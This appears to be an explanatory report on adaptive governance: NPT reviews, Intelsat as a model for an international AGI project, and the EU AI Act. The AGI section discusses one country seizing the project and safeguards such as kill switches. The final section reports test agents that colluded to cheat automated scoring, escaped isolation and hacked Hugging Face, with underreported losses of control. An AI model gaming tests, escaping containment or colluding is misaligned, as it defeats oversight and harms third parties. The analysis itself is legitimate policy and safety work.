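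The inspectors had done better than in Iraq, but detecting the violation did not stop it. The NPT lets a country leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. A government can use its membership to acquire nuclear technology and then withdraw. Other members have since proposed making withdrawal harder, or requiring a country that leaves to return the technology, but they have not agreed on a change.

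The blog Völkerrechtsblog contrasts North Korea, which faced only sanctions after withdrawing from the treaty, with Iran, which has suffered military strikes while still a member. It warns that Iran could follow North Korea's example. Other governments may also conclude that having a bomb outside the treaty is safer than remaining a member without one.

The NPT has still done better than many people feared in 1968. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, instead of as many as 28. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea is also outside it. Nobody can say exactly how much of this success the treaty caused, because alliances, the cost of a weapons programme and American pressure also discouraged countries from building bombs.

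### The review conference of 2026

Members met in New York for four weeks in April and May 2026 to review the treaty. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, prepared four versions of a final document but did not put the last one forward because he could see that members did not agree. Members had last adopted a final document in 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026). This was the first time three conferences in a row had failed (Elbahtimy, *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, 2026).

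Each failure had a different immediate cause. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on the Middle East zone that members had promised to support twenty years earlier. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant. In 2026 an important obstacle was a sentence declaring that Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) cites diplomats who said the United States insisted on keeping the sentence. Iran rejected it and also objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites.

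Negotiators had already weakened the text to reach a compromise. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what they removed from the first draft, including criticism of countries that were expanding their arsenals and a reference to keeping nuclear weapons under human control. Even if members had adopted the final version, it would not have changed the treaty.

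The treaty's obligations remain in force after a failed conference, which protects the treaty but also reduces the pressure to agree. Before 1995, members knew they would have to decide whether the NPT continued. Since then, governments have been able to block a review and keep all the benefits of membership, much as WTO members kept their existing rights when the Doha talks failed. A series of fixed terms would have kept up the pressure, but a single deadlock might have ended the treaty. Given how badly the last three conferences went, a permanent treaty may have been the safer choice.

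Viet said that the treaty's procedures had gone about 26 years without an update. On the last day, the United States proposed separately adopting the failed document's paragraphs on improving the review process. Japan supported the idea, but Russia and China opposed it, so the process did not change. The next conference will be in 2031.

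## Intelsat's interim agreement and the AGI project modelled on it

Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, owned and ran the first global network of communications satellites. The governments that founded it planned from the start to replace their first agreement, whereas the GATT was provisional only by accident. They signed an interim agreement in 1964, made quickly and for a limited period, which required them to negotiate a lasting one. The lasting agreement took effect in 1973. Members of the NPT also had a chance to change their treaty, after 25 years, but they made it permanent as it stood.

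The philosopher Will MacAskill and his colleague Rose Hadshar suggest that governments could copy this two-stage design if they build artificial general intelligence (AGI) together. AGI is AI that matches the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant mental work. The main doubt about the idea is that the second stage might never come, because by then one country might be too powerful to need a new deal.

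### A quick deal on American terms

In April 1961 the Soviet Union put the first person into space, and President John F. Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. The country was behind in crewed flight but ahead in communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by MacAskill and Hadshar, describes a second motive for building a satellite system. AT&T, which carried almost all American international calls, was planning its own, and officials expected it to neglect poorer countries that the government hoped to win over from communism. In August 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to build a global system with other countries.

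William Gilbert Carter, the State Department official who worked full-time on the international side, recalled that "there really was no plan at all" for it (COMSAT History Project, *Interview with William Gilbert Carter*, 1985). Britain and Canada asked for talks soon after the law passed. Carter wrote a position paper, and the three countries met in October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis.

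European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realized they lacked the technology. The US State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation* (1964) predicted that American bargaining power "may well be at its peak" in the system's early years. It also predicted that the Europeans might want assurances about the final organization before letting COMSAT manage the interim one. COMSAT preferred to negotiate with each country separately, but the Europeans insisted on bargaining as a group, according to *Memorandum From the Legal Adviser (Chayes) to the Under Secretary of State*.

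The United States kept the UN and developing countries out of the talks because it expected them to demand one vote per country and feared that the Soviet Union would use the UN to cause delay. The remaining governments signed the interim agreement on 20 August 1964, two years after Congress created COMSAT.

Each member's votes matched its share of the investment, which depended on how much it was likely to use the network. The United States started with 60.1 percent. Its share shrank as other countries joined, but newcomers could hold only 17 percent between them. Forethought calculates that the American share could never fall below 50.5 percent, which was enough to win any ordinary vote alone.

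Fourteen kinds of decision, including the type of satellite, budgets and large contracts, needed 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member's vote. With the original shares, the threshold was 72.6 percent. Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5 percent between them, so the United States, the largest member, also needed some European support. If members were still deadlocked after 60 days on certain urgent matters, such as launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 points, which those three allies could supply. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

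### A duty to negotiate, with no end date

The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) required Intelsat's governing committee to recommend lasting arrangements by 1 January 1969. The United States had to call a conference within three months of receiving the committee's report, and the parties would aim to have a new agreement in force by 1 January 1970.

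The interim agreement had no end date, however. It would remain in force until a new one replaced it, so the United States could have kept its majority by drawing out the talks. The committee even had to consider whether to make the interim arrangements permanent.

Intelsat launched its first satellite, Early Bird, in April 1965 and achieved global coverage in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. The conference opened in February 1969. Leonard Marks, who first led the American delegation, hoped to finish in one meeting, but the talks took 27 months. Japan and Australia proposed a compromise in 1970, and the conference approved the final text in May 1971. The agreement took effect in February 1973, three years late and eight and a half years after the interim agreement.

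Under the new agreement, no member could cast more than 40 percent of the votes, however much it used the network. COMSAT had to hand over management to Intelsat by 1979. Countries could set up regional satellite systems after Intelsat reviewed them, although the United States had wanted a single global system.

### Why the United States kept its promise

In the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (1985), Washburn, who led the delegation after Marks and his replacement, explained why COMSAT gave way. Intelsat grew from 69 members to 79 during the talks, and COMSAT's managers saw that one American company could not keep control of an organization that large. They also expected American use of the network to grow more slowly than everyone else's combined.

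The United States needed the other members too. A global network required ground stations in other countries and international agreement on radio frequencies. Washington also wanted credit for sharing the technology, and would have lost much of that credit by refusing to renegotiate. Lipscy argues more generally in *Renegotiating the World Order* that competition makes international institutions more willing to change. By 1969 Europe was already planning its own satellites.

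The United States also gave up less than the voting figures suggest, because members could change who controlled the network more easily than they could change the network itself. During the interim years, it had secured the geostationary satellites it wanted. These stay above one point on the equator, so they work with simpler ground stations than the lower satellites AT&T was developing. This suited both poorer countries and the American military. The interim agreement also required its successor to protect the founders' investments and keep the aim of a single global system.

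America's rockets gave it further leverage, because Europe had no working launcher of its own until 1979. In January 1971 U. Alexis Johnson wrote about European plans for regional satellites in *Letter From the Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs (Johnson)*. He proposed that the United States guarantee launches only for satellites that two-thirds of Intelsat's members had approved. He thought approval very unlikely if the United States objected that a satellite would harm Intelsat.

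Intelsat's rules on rival systems later favoured the United States. Negotiators had agreed that its findings on such systems would only be recommendations, with no penalty for ignoring them. By 1985 American regulators were approving private competitors to Intelsat, and Washburn pointed out that the United States could go ahead even if the other members objected.

Intelsat is therefore good evidence that a dominant country will renegotiate when it expects its dominance to fade and can lose some control without serious harm, but it is weaker evidence about what a country will do when its lead is growing.

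### The plan for an Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill and Hadshar conclude from Intelsat that governments can move faster by starting with a few allies and an interim agreement, and that weighted voting with supermajority requirements can give those allies some influence while leaving primary control with the United States. They add that a joint project could steer the technology towards safer uses, much as Intelsat chose one kind of satellite over another. They consider Intelsat a promising model if governments build AGI together, but do not argue that governments should definitely do so.

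MacAskill worked out a detailed version in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). Its nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the supply of advanced chips. Other countries, including China, could join later with less influence. The founders would hire one or more companies to build AGI and would ban the largest training runs outside the project unless it approved them.

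| Who holds the shares | Percent |
|---|---|
| United States | 52 |
| The other eight founders together | 15 |
| Reserved for all countries that follow the project's basic rules | 10 |
| For sale to other countries, companies and individuals | 23 |

Votes would be allocated by share, though only countries could vote. The United States could therefore make most decisions alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. These decisions include when to release a model, what limits to place on its goals and whether to publish its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Publishing the weights would be very hard to reverse, because anyone who had copied them could keep using them.

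Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) argues that this division, which gives other countries a real say over only a few decisions, would provide most of the benefits of an international project while making the project easier for Washington to accept and less likely to get stuck in bureaucracy.

The United States might be able to reach the two-thirds supermajority alone, because the plan does not make clear whether shares owned by companies count towards the total when countries vote. If they do not, and companies buy the whole 23 percent, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5 percent. The rule that two-thirds of the founders must agree would still restrain it, but MacAskill's draft treaty leaves that rule out.

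The draft treaty is explicitly interim. Members would have to make lasting arrangements within five years of developing AGI or in 2045, whichever came first.

### The first AGI project as a world government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) gives a further reason to make the rules provisional. It argues that if the people who run the first AGI project can control their AI, they decide its goals and whom it obeys. If AGI then leads quickly to superintelligence, the project might automate most of the economy, build an army and stop anyone else from catching up. It would then be a world government in practice, even if nobody had intended it.

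This depends on AI progress being very fast, continuing for a long time and staying concentrated in one project. Forethought thinks this possibility is serious enough to plan for, but also describes a future in which competitors soon catch up and existing governments cope.

If the project came to govern the world, its founders would have written a constitution for the world, probably a bad one, while trying to set up a technology programme. Forethought therefore wants them to set a date for renegotiation, by which time people would have thought more about the problem and could use advanced AI to help.

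Voting rules show how hard it would be to get the design right at the first attempt. Forethought would fix each country's share of the votes, because a country might otherwise gain power by creating huge numbers of digital citizens. But fixed shares could become very unfair as real populations changed. A later agreement could correct this if the countries that benefited from the old shares allowed it.

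Forethought also argues that having several governments in charge would make dictatorship less likely, and its *Thoughts on AGI and world government* illustrates this with a simple model. Suppose each leader of a democracy has a 20 percent chance of wanting to turn the project into an autocracy, and four leaders would have to agree to do it. If their intentions are independent, the chance that all four want to is 0.2⁴, or 0.16 percent. But leaders may influence one another. The model also assumes that no country could seize the project alone, though a country with half of the computers on its territory might be able to.

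### Why would the leading country renegotiate?

The plan has a commitment problem. A government may sincerely promise to share power later but have good reason to break the promise when the time comes. If other governments foresee this, the promise is worth little to them from the start.

A self-interested country would renegotiate only if it would lose more by refusing than it would gain by keeping the interim terms. In 1969, the United States could have kept control of a telephone and television network by refusing, but it could also have lost the cooperation of dozens of countries. Control of an AGI project might be far more valuable. A country with superintelligent AI might also lose less by refusing, because it might no longer need foreign chips, workers or soldiers.

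The timing makes this worse. In the 1960s both sides expected the American lead to shrink, so the Europeans could wait for better terms. Forethought acknowledges that if American dominance in AI grows instead, the United States may be less willing to trade later influence for early control. Under MacAskill's draft, the final negotiations could come up to five years after AGI, when one country's advantage might be greatest. If change came ten times faster, as MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine, those five years would bring fifty years' worth.

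This difficulty doesn't arise in Koremenos's model of renegotiation, which assumes that bargaining power stays the same. A promise to renegotiate the terms of an AGI project would have to be enforceable even after bargaining power had changed.

MacAskill would put half of the project's computing power in the United States and half in other founding countries. Leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The project would also encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders, so that at least two-thirds of the founders would be needed to unlock them.

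These safeguards are aimed directly at an American takeover, but they would be more reliable before one began than afterwards. American troops could occupy the sites in the United States and try to disconnect the switches. Computers running a model also need its weights in usable form, so a government that seized a working data centre might be able to copy them.

In a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, MacAskill writes that "plausibly, the US wouldn't stand for this". He offers a milder version, suggested by Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy its own. The United States might find this easier to accept, but it would keep its own chips if the others destroyed theirs. The arrangement would deter a takeover only if those chips were too few for the United States to keep its advantage.

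Requiring a two-thirds majority for major decisions would let allies stop the United States from making some dangerous ones, such as releasing a model too early. But it would not help them get a new agreement, because amending the treaty also requires two-thirds of the votes and all the other members together have only 48 percent. The United States could therefore block any change and keep the interim terms.

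On paper, it would work better to reverse the rule, so that the interim terms lapse unless two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders renew them. The United States would then need its allies' agreement to keep its majority, much as the WTO's reversed consensus rule allows a ruling to be blocked only if the winner of the dispute agrees.

Intelsat's interim agreement stayed in force when the parties missed their deadline, which let the United States keep its majority for longer. MacAskill's draft does not specify what would happen after a missed deadline. If the AGI project lost its legal authority, whoever controlled the data centres would probably take over, so an automatic end date could help the strongest member.

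The members would need a penalty default that the strongest member disliked. For example, the treaty could automatically cut the American vote to 40 percent, or require the project to stop training new models until everyone agreed. The members could agree on this default before anyone had AGI, so they would not need a new concession from the United States afterwards, but somebody would still have to enforce it.

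**Limits on the AI itself.** MacAskill's draft would bar the project from building an AI loyal to a single country or person. If this worked, the AI might refuse to help the United States break the treaty, even after American troops had occupied the data centres. This limit could be the strongest of these safeguards because it would not depend on other countries keeping up militarily. But developers would have to make the AI reliably follow the treaty and stop anyone from retraining it. An AI that enforced the treaty too rigidly could also create the lock-in that the interim design is meant to avoid.

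### MacAskill's replies and the differences from satellites

MacAskill answers the commitment problem mainly by pointing to the other countries' bargaining power. Japan, South Korea, Germany and the Netherlands could withhold chips or the equipment for making them. Allies could close their markets to American AI, stop their citizens from working on it or start a rival project. Some countries might threaten cyberattacks or even war if they believed an American AGI would leave them powerless. MacAskill adds that the plan requires few concessions from Washington, so the threats might not have to be very credible.

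This better explains why the United States might join than why it would renegotiate later. Chip suppliers have the most leverage while the project still needs new chips, and the plan could reduce that leverage by helping the United States secure its supplies. Forethought notes that a project run by several governments would be harder for outsiders to restrain, since it could control the whole chip supply chain and have fewer adversaries. Much would then depend on whether its members could restrain one another.

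MacAskill and Hadshar discuss four main differences between AGI and communications satellites:

- AGI could be worth far more. They cite estimates of about $23 billion for the satellite communications market and more than $600 billion for AI. Countries may accept a small share of something so valuable, but the leading country would also gain more by keeping it all.
- AGI would matter more to armed forces. Militaries built their own secret satellite networks and left Intelsat to run a commercial one. AGI would be harder to divide in this way, so they suggest giving only a few close allies full access to the technology.
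- Governments had more experience with satellites. NASA and the US Defense Department had developed much of the early technology, while private companies lead in AI and own most of its chips.
- The United States depends more on its allies for AI than it did for satellites. This gives them more bargaining power, though it could also slow the first negotiation.

The hardest question for an AGI project modelled on Intelsat is whether anyone could enforce the members' commitments once one of them had a decisive advantage. The proposal lists this among the subjects for future work.

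The safest time to renegotiate would be before AGI, while members still need each other and nobody is sure who will benefit most. That would mean holding the first review after a year or two, and probably several more before anyone built AGI. Intelsat took two years to set up and another eight and a half to replace its interim agreement, so governments would have to work much faster on a harder problem. Even frequent reviews would come too late if an unrecoverable failure, such as losing control of an AI system, happened first.

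MacAskill has become more hesitant about the project since he first wrote the plan. In Forethought's footnotes, he gives more weight to the possibility that AI improving its own software will lead to a fairly modest acceleration, and that companies will have commercial reasons to make AI do what people want. If he is right, the leading country would be less likely to gain decisive power and more likely to renegotiate, but governments would also have less reason to build AGI together.

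## The EU AI Act and its provisions for updating itself

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024 and gives the EU several ways to change the rules as AI develops. The EU expected to keep the Act and correct parts of it, as the parties to the Montreal Protocol do with their limits on chemicals, whereas Intelsat's founders planned to replace their whole agreement after a few years. The Act is therefore a good test of whether a law designed to adapt can keep pace with AI. So far the EU has made one large revision, in July 2026, through ordinary legislation.

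The Act bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring. It sets requirements for high-risk uses in eight areas, including hiring, education and policing, and for AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices. It also has rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, with stricter ones for the most capable. The European Commission, the EU's executive, left these models out of its 2021 proposal. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), governments and the European Parliament added them during the negotiations. ChatGPT had come out since the proposal, so the Act needed a major update before it was adopted.

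### How the EU can change the rules

The Commission can change some details itself through a delegated act. It drafts the change, consults experts and notifies Parliament and the Council, where the member governments vote. The change takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, and either can extend that period by another three.

One of these powers lets the Commission amend the list of high-risk uses. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7*, it can add a use only if the use falls within one of the eight existing areas and is at least as risky as those already listed. The Commission has to weigh eleven factors, including how easily the harm could be reversed, and it must not treat harm to health, safety or fundamental rights as easily reversible. Adding a ninth area or a new ban would need ordinary legislation.

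The Commission can also change the computing threshold above which a general-purpose model falls under the strictest rules. The Act states those rules broadly and leaves the detail to a code of practice. Independent experts drafted the code in just over nine months, with comments from hundreds of companies, researchers and campaign groups, and published it in July 2025, ten weeks late. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but a company that follows the code can use it to show that it complies with the Act. The Commission can have the code revised without changing the law.

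Member states also have to set up regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out AI products under a regulator's supervision before selling them. *Article 112* requires the European Commission to check the bans and the high-risk uses every year, report on the eight areas by August 2028, and review the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that.

| Tool | Time it takes | Use by December 2026 |
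|---|---|---|
| Delegated act on high-risk uses | Drafting, then three to six months | Power may not start until December 2027 |
| Delegated act on the computing threshold | Drafting, then three to six months | No commitment to an update as of April 2026 |
| Yearly review of bans and high-risk uses | One year | First review nine months late |
| Review of the whole Act | Every four years from 2029 | Not yet due |
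| Code of practice | Nine months for the first version | In use since 2025 |
| Sandboxes | Three years to set up, under the current deadline | Due by August 2027; Spain began a pilot early |
| Ordinary legislation | 39 months for the Act, eight for its first revision | One revision, in July 2026 |

A delegated act is quick compared with most of the treaty changes in earlier sections. But if a fast AI transition compressed a century of change into ten years, two and a half years' worth of change would happen during the three-month wait alone.

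### The first yearly review

The European Commission should have finished its first yearly review in August 2025, according to *AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April* (Bertuzzi, 2026). It sent its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) to Parliament and the Council on 20 May 2026. The Commission had questioned national officials in meetings in May and June 2025, so some of their answers were almost a year old by the time it sent the report.

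Most of the officials saw no need to change the bans, and many thought the same about the high-risk list. They pointed out that the bans had applied only since February 2025, that nobody could enforce them until August 2026, and that the high-risk rules did not apply yet. One country suggested banning AI systems intended to develop or distribute malware. The Commission thought other EU laws probably covered the danger and promised to keep watching it.

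The officials reasonably wanted experience before changing the rules. But if governments delay a rule because it is not ready, they also delay the experience they need to improve it. The Commission tried to make up for this by studying databases of AI incidents, which can reveal harm before a rule applies.

The EU acted faster on sexual deepfakes. In a letter that Bertuzzi reported in March 2026, the Commission told a member of Parliament that the existing bans did not cover them. Parliament and the Council were already negotiating other changes to the Act, so they could quickly add a ban on AI systems that make realistic intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A general-purpose image generator can stay on the market if it has adequate safeguards against such use. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, about nine months after Bertuzzi's report.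 This is the clearest case so far of the EU finding and closing a gap in the Act.

### The Digital Omnibus

The Commission proposed a bill called the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025. The first rules for high-risk AI systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but companies did not have the technical standards they needed to comply. The Commission had asked two European standards bodies for these in May 2023, but they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Many governments were also late in setting up the authorities to enforce the rules.

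The Commission proposed that the rules for the eight areas apply six months after it confirmed that enough standards and guidance were ready, and no later than 2 December 2027. Parliament and the Council kept the December 2027 date but dropped the link to the standards and guidance. Companies now know when they must comply, but the rules will not start earlier if the standards are ready sooner.

| Rule | Old date | New date |
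|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses in the eight areas | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| National sandboxes | August 2026 | August 2027 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | August 2026 | December 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes intimate images without consent | None | December 2026 |

The old start date put pressure on the negotiators. If they had failed to agree by 2 August 2026, the high-risk rules would have taken effect without the standards, so the date worked much like a penalty default. The Omnibus came into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline.

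The delay will have some lasting effects. High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start will have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The delay gives companies 16 more months to launch systems under this exemption, but many systems will probably lose it because AI products change often.

The delay may also have postponed one of the Act's updating tools, the Commission's power to amend the high-risk list. That power is in the same part of the Act as the delayed rules, and artificialintelligenceact.eu gives its starting date as 2 December 2027. The review of the whole Act is still due in August 2029. By then companies will have had 20 months under the rules for the eight areas and 12 months under those for products.

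### Missed deadlines or lobbying?

The EU's official explanation is that it learned from experience. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) states that the late standards and national authorities made compliance more burdensome than expected. This is at least partly right. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one of the standards, on quality management, so companies would have had to follow the original timetable with almost no technical guidance. The EU also tightened some rules and gave a larger role to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

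Critics see the delay as a concession to industry. In July 2025 more than forty European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in an open letter. A Commission spokesman ruled out a pause that week, but the Commission proposed a delay four months later. The Omnibus also relaxed rules that had little to do with missing standards. Companies must now support their staff in learning about AI, but no longer have to ensure that they know enough about it. The Omnibus also moved AI in machinery from the Act's main requirements to the EU's separate law on machines.

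Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, reports that companies found the EU's wider deregulation too slow, while digital-rights groups thought it went too far. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". In her view, they mainly gave Brussels more time.

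The missed deadlines explain the delay better than lobbying does, but lobbying probably explains more of the other relaxations. The two causes are hard to separate completely, because companies supply many of the experts who write the standards. Either way, the EU learned how hard it was to prepare for the high-risk rules, but it could not have learned whether they protect people, because nobody had yet had to follow them.

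### A computing threshold that is out of date in two ways

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in the strictest category if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (individual calculations). The developer must then test the model for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. Some American rules, including a California law of 2025, use a threshold of 10²⁶. Computation is a stand-in for what a model can do, with the advantage that developers can estimate it before the trained model exists to be tested.

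The EU's negotiators set the threshold in 2023. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities but gave low priority to other criteria for identifying risky models. The Omnibus did not change the threshold.

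It is not obvious whether the threshold should go up or down. Suppose, with invented figures, that better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year. An ability that took 10²⁵ operations at the start would take 10²⁵ ÷ 3³, or about 3.7 × 10²³, three years later. To keep covering models with that ability, the Commission would have to divide the threshold by 27. But if the largest training runs also tripled in size each year, it would have to multiply the threshold by 27 to keep covering only the largest models.

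The wording of the Act supports both lowering and raising the threshold. According to the text quoted on ai-act-law.eu, the Commission must adjust the threshold in light of "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency" so that it reflects "the state of the art". The first phrase suggests lowering the number, since developers need less computation than before. The second suggests raising it if the leading models use more computation.

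Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on the danger. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon is just as dangerous after better models come out, so the threshold should fall if that is the worry. If the worry is unfamiliar abilities that appear first in the leading models, regulators could let the threshold rise and concentrate on fewer developers.

Neither change would deal with computation after training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that improvements increasingly come from techniques developers apply after initial training. One is to let a model use more computing power to work through intermediate steps before it answers. This has brought particularly large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science. The EU counts fine-tuning before release towards the threshold, but not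 the computation a model uses to answer questions. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ operations would stay below the threshold even if its users gave it a hundred times as much computing power for each hard problem.

The American threshold of 10²⁶ operations may be too high to cover some leading models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. The EU's lower threshold is more likely to cover such models, but it also covers many weaker ones.

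Setting the threshold too low is probably better than setting it too high. A developer whose model wrongly falls above the threshold has extra work to do, but can argue under the Act that the model does not belong there. If a dangerous model falls below the threshold, the public may find out only after it has caused harm. The Commission can move such a model into the strictest category, for example after a warning from its scientific panel, but somebody has to notice the model first.

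Regulators could instead base thresholds on tests of what models can do. But Bengio and colleagues also report that testing before release has become less reliable, because models more often recognize that they are being tested or exploit loopholes in the tests. Such thresholds could therefore miss a dangerous model too. California's law keeps its computing threshold but requires a state agency to recommend every year, starting in 2027, whether to update it.

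Since 2024, the Commission has had the power to change the EU's compute threshold by delegated act. This could take a few months, which is faster than going through California's legislature. The delay has been in deciding to act, as it was with the veto in the GATT.

### What sandboxes can test

Financial regulators have used sandboxes the longest. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened one in 2016 that let firms offer a new financial product to a limited number of customers. In a 2017 review, it reported that about a third of the first group had made major changes to their business models before a wider launch. *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) found that firms raised about 15 percent more capital in the two years after they entered the sandbox.

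These results suggest that sandboxes help small firms understand the rules and attract investors. They provide much less evidence on whether customers were safer. Because firms volunteer and the regulator chooses among them, the firms most likely to cause trouble may never take part.

Under the AI Act, a company and a regulator agree on a plan to test a product for a limited time, sometimes with real users. If the company follows the plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith, it cannot be fined for breaking the Act during the trial, though it still has to pay for any harm it causes. The regulator sees how the product works and where the rules are unclear. This is close to experimentalist governance if regulators in different countries compare their results and use them to change the rules.

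Small trials often miss rare failures. If a system fails dangerously once in 100,000 uses, there is about a 95 percent chance that a trial of 5,000 uses will produce no failures. A sandbox also cannot show what happens when thousands of companies rely on the same model and it makes the same mistake everywhere, or what criminals will do with a product once anyone can buy it. Testing the most dangerous abilities with real users would itself be too risky.

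The EU has also left itself little time to use the results. Member states have until August 2027 to open their sandboxes, four months before the first high-risk rules apply.

### Licensed private regulators

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose a different way to keep rules up to date. In *Regulatory Markets* (2026), they argue that governments lack the expertise and speed to write detailed rules for AI. A government would instead set the results it wanted, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators to achieve those results. Every AI company would have to buy the services of one of these regulators, and the regulators would compete to find cheaper and more effective methods.

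The private regulators could change their tests and technical requirements without waiting for a new law. The government would check their results and could withdraw the licence of any regulator that performed badly. Several methods would be in use at once, so officials could compare them instead of trying one at a time.

The main objection is that companies would choose the most lenient regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate their investments, and the agencies gave high ratings to many that later failed. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by auditing the regulators and revoking licences. That could work for car accidents, which happen often enough to count. It would be much harder for a disaster that had never happened, because careless and careful regulators would both have no failures on record until the first one occurred.

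### Trying out rules in a simulation

Governments could also test a rule on simulated people and companies before adopting it. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) tried this with taxes in *The AI Economist*. They built a small simulated economy in which AI workers gathered materials, traded them and built houses, while another AI adjusted the tax rates. The workers learned to earn more and to avoid tax, and the tax-setting AI learned to respond. Its rates achieved a 16 percent better trade-off between equality and productivity than a leading formula from economics.

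In a simulation of AI policy, companies might decide whether to report an accident or whether to split up a training run to stay below a threshold. Such simulations would be most useful for finding loopholes like the overlooked veto over appointing WTO judges.

The main objection is that the simulation includes only the choices and motives its designers gave it, and real people may behave differently. When Zheng and colleagues had people play a simpler version of their economy, the AI's tax rates did only about as well as the established formula on the same trade-off. Tax experts at least have decades of data on how people respond to taxes, but designers of AI rules would have to guess how companies would use abilities that no model yet has. Those guesses would be least reliable in a fast transition, when governments would have the least time to check them against experience.

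## The July 2026 Hugging Face break-in and proposals to slow AI development

Real accidents can reveal problems that simulations miss, if people survive them and work out what went wrong. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models and data. The break-in did limited damage. Investigators, companies, a state government and members of Congress responded to the dangers it exposed, but almost five months later Congress had not passed a law that would make another break-in less likely.

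### What the agents did

OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills, and the agents were supposed to be cut off from the internet and from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), between 7 and 13 July about 1,200 agents used an unauthorized message board to help each other cheat on the test, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, worked with Redwood Research, an AI safety group, on the investigation. Ryan Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, summarized the findings in a post with the same title.

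The agents most often joined to find out how the test's automatic scoring worked, so that they could trick it. Greenblatt and the other investigators found that the agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive people.

Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models or data, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI said its own customers' data and services were unaffected. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the agents also got into at least one other company, Modal Labs. The break-in was easily endurable in Bostrom's sense of the term.

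The break-in was also one of many failures. OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorized message boards in training since May, and they continued to intrude into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. California alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 tests, but had told the public about only 27. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, Anthropic had reported similar escapes, and METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies.

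AI companies therefore already have plenty of survivable failures to learn from. METR wants them to log every such incident and investigate the worst ones, ideally with outside researchers. The investigators would try to find out what motivated the agents and how training produced those motives.

### What the investigation left out

METR and Redwood published their report on 26 August, 44 days after the period they studied. That is very fast compared with public inquiries, but the agreement with OpenAI limited them to studying how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together around the Hugging Face attack. They could not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the agents had got into its systems, or whether its planned repairs were adequate. A government would need to know those things to write a new rule.

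They also had no access to the model responsible for most of the attack, because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 records of the agents' activity, far too many for three people to read in the time available, so the investigators used other AI models to analyse the records. LessWrong readers discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* pointed out that the main model used for this analysis, GPT-5.6 Sol, had itself played a small part in the incident. According to the report, one AI analyst failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive, although the investigators found no evidence that this was deliberate.

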